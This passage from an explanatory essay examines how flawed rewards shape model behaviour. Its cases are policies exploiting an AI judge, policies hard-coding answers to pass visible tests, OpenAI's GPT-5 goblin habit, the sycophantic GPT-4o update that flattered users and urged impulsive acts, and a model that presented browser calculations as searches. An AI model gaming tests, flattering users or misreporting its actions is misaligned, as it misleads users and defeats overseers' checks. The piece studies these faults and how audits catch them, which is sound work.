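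However, only 19 of 174,760 natural responses belonged to any of the 14 types, so a sample of 512 would have had about a 5% chance of containing one. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy these answers before training it against the judge. In three control runs without this step, the policy didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. Their forecast also covers only the first exploit. In several runs, a type with a lower initial product but a higher acceptance rate later overtook the first one.

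An initial sample is also a poor guide to how soon exploitation of a flaw will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes and measured how long it took for at least half of the policy's outputs to exploit a loophole. A policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that cheated less. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the number of responses per task and the learning rate. In one set of tasks, the model could earn full reward by passing a few visible tests. At first, most solutions that passed only those tests were honest but wrong, and few contained hard-coded answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated.

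## Two faults that reached ChatGPT users

Luo and colleagues could measure the true outcome of every robot run, which a company can rarely do for a chatbot's answers. OpenAI has nevertheless published detailed accounts of two faults in ChatGPT that rewards helped cause. Its models mentioned goblins too often, and one model flattered its users. OpenAI has not released the reward models or the scored answers, so outsiders can't repeat its analysis.

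### A reward that favoured goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

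Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and staff traced many of them to one setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for the Nerdy option told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that option.

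The instructions explained part of this gap, but the growth from one model to the next suggested that training was amplifying the habit. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

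OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the preference was. There must have been at least 21, because no smaller number can give 76.2% (16 of 21). If the reward had no tendency to favour the words and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would show a preference for them only about 1.3% of the time. So the preference was probably real, but it needn't have been strong. Under the exponential formula, an excess reward of just 1β multiplies an output's odds by 2.7.

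### What ordinary samples could show

An inspector reading scored answers one at a time would probably have missed the problem, because one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, and a reward for a nerdy personality should give playful answers high scores. The fault shows up only in averages over many answers, much as the robot's flaw showed up once Luo and colleagues sorted failures by kind.

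Calculating those averages takes a moderate amount of data. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain "goblin" and that these outputs score 0.2 standard deviations higher than the rest. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 outputs containing "goblin", or 20,000 outputs in total. A large training run normally produces far more than that.

The auditor also has to think of the word to test, unless they test every word. Testing 50,000 words at the 5% level would produce about 2,500 false alarms, so the auditor would need a much stricter threshold, but this raises the number of outputs needed for each word only from about 200 to about 820. It is harder to decide which of the preferences found this way are mistakes. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same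 habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score. Playful answers might score higher for other reasons and also happen to mention more goblins. An auditor could test this by replacing the word and scoring the answer again, as researchers did with hand-edited game screens. The cause matters little for predicting the policy, because optimization favours high-scoring outputs whatever the reason for their scores, but it matters more for repairing the fault. If the reward favours whimsical metaphors in general, a penalty on "goblin" could lead the model to mention raccoons more often instead.

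### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those outputs during training, they increased by nearly the same factor in outputs written without the instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 10% of Nerdy outputs, they might rise from 0.01% to 0.1% of others. Most mentions can therefore still come from the Nerdy personality even after the habit has spread beyond it.

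OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training and describes a feedback loop that could reinforce it:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain creature words.
2. The policy produces such words more often.
3. Developers reuse some of the policy's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses.
4. The model becomes still more likely to produce the words.

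A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't say how much of the spread came from these examples and how much from reinforcement learning directly.

Later experiments suggest that the prompt used in training strongly affects how far a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to show four habits, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). They then measured how much more often each of the 120 resulting models showed its habit under the training prompt than under other prompts. Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The more a training prompt shifted the model's internal activations away from their default, the more the habit tended to stay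 confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

In one test, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under a playful prompt than under the others. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, since equal relative growth can leave a very large gap in percentage points. The results also suggest that reusing Nerdy outputs as examples for the default assistant would effectively spread the habit. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused outputs kept their Nerdy instructions.

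Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy on reward hacking, using a KL penalty to preserve the model's responses under a reference persona. The remedy reduced hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while keeping the gains in accuracy.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in it. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit.

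Outsiders noticed the instruction too. The day before OpenAI published its explanation, the business professor Ethan Mollick guessed in a post that the model would mention goblins a lot without it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the post. A model can learn such a habit from examples alone, so auditing the newest model's rewards might not reveal where the habit came from.

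### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A more serious fault had reached users a year earlier. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

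The update combined several changes, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

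Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how two such changes can combine to cause a fault, suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer's total reward is 0.3 lower than a candid answer's, and that each change raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.1, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training begins to favour it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal, so an auditor must test the combined reward with its final weights.

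It is unclear whether OpenAI had used the ratings in training before this update. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the signals it used to teach its models, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, read the longer account as describing the first such use of the ratings. This surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years.

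### A missing test and an outweighed warning

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
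| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None in the release process |

The account shows that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release checks.

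OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the tested conversations were unrepresentative. OpenAI concedes that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, which could mean they lacked suitable conversations, scoring or both. But the A/B test used conversations with real users. A small or brief test might have missed effects that build up over time, but flattery was probably present in the answers. The test recorded whether users liked those answers and didn't check them for honesty.

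The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because both relied on user approval. The model's ratings would have risen whether it had learned to flatter people or had become more helpful. The test was closer to checking a policy with its own reward model than to measuring the true reward.

User approval may have influenced the result a second time, when OpenAI chose among candidate versions of the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested these on users. Users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and returned to it more often. Choosing a version this way is a form of best-of-N, applied to whole models with user approval as the score.

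The third possible explanation, that OpenAI had a warning but gave other evidence more weight, is also clearly true. The evaluations and the A/B test were positive, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake in the account was that OpenAI trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over its human testers.

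It is less certain how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the reporters are right, people at OpenAI had identified the fault before release, so the company had more than a vague feeling as a warning, even without an evaluation for sycophancy.

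Restoring an earlier version didn't fully remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with that version, both models in the test were sycophantic.

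### New release checks

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination to block a launch. It promised to act on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add an optional early trial for some releases. It also planned to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and to list known limitations when it announced updates.

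Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agreed that the company should have had tests for sycophancy. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asked what such tests would have shown. OpenAI has not published a score for the withdrawn update, so nobody outside the company can say whether its later test would have caught it.

Some evidence suggests that a prepared test can track sycophancy in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a fall of 64%. OpenAI had also begun to measure sycophancy in a random sample of answers from A/B tests, and early results showed falls of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned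 to avoid the flattery that method detects while keeping subtler forms.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic at the time of the rollback. Sycophancy remains common in harder tests. On *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 53.8% of the sycophancy tests and the newer GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. Both models most often broke the rule to resist pressure from the user.

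OpenAI has also begun to replay recent real conversations before a release. It removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and grades the result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that coverage then depends mainly on the number of conversations and the sensitivity of the audit. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), typical estimates of how often a model would misbehave were wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

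Outside auditors can replay public conversations instead of recent private ones, but the average error rises from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This lets them measure a model's flattery but not inspect the reward that encouraged it.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the rise in goblin mentions after GPT-5.1. They searched for new kinds of misalignment and found one, in which a model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. A fondness for goblins didn't count as misalignment. When OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.5, the checks it described in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) were for disallowed content and deception, and the model launched with the goblin habit.
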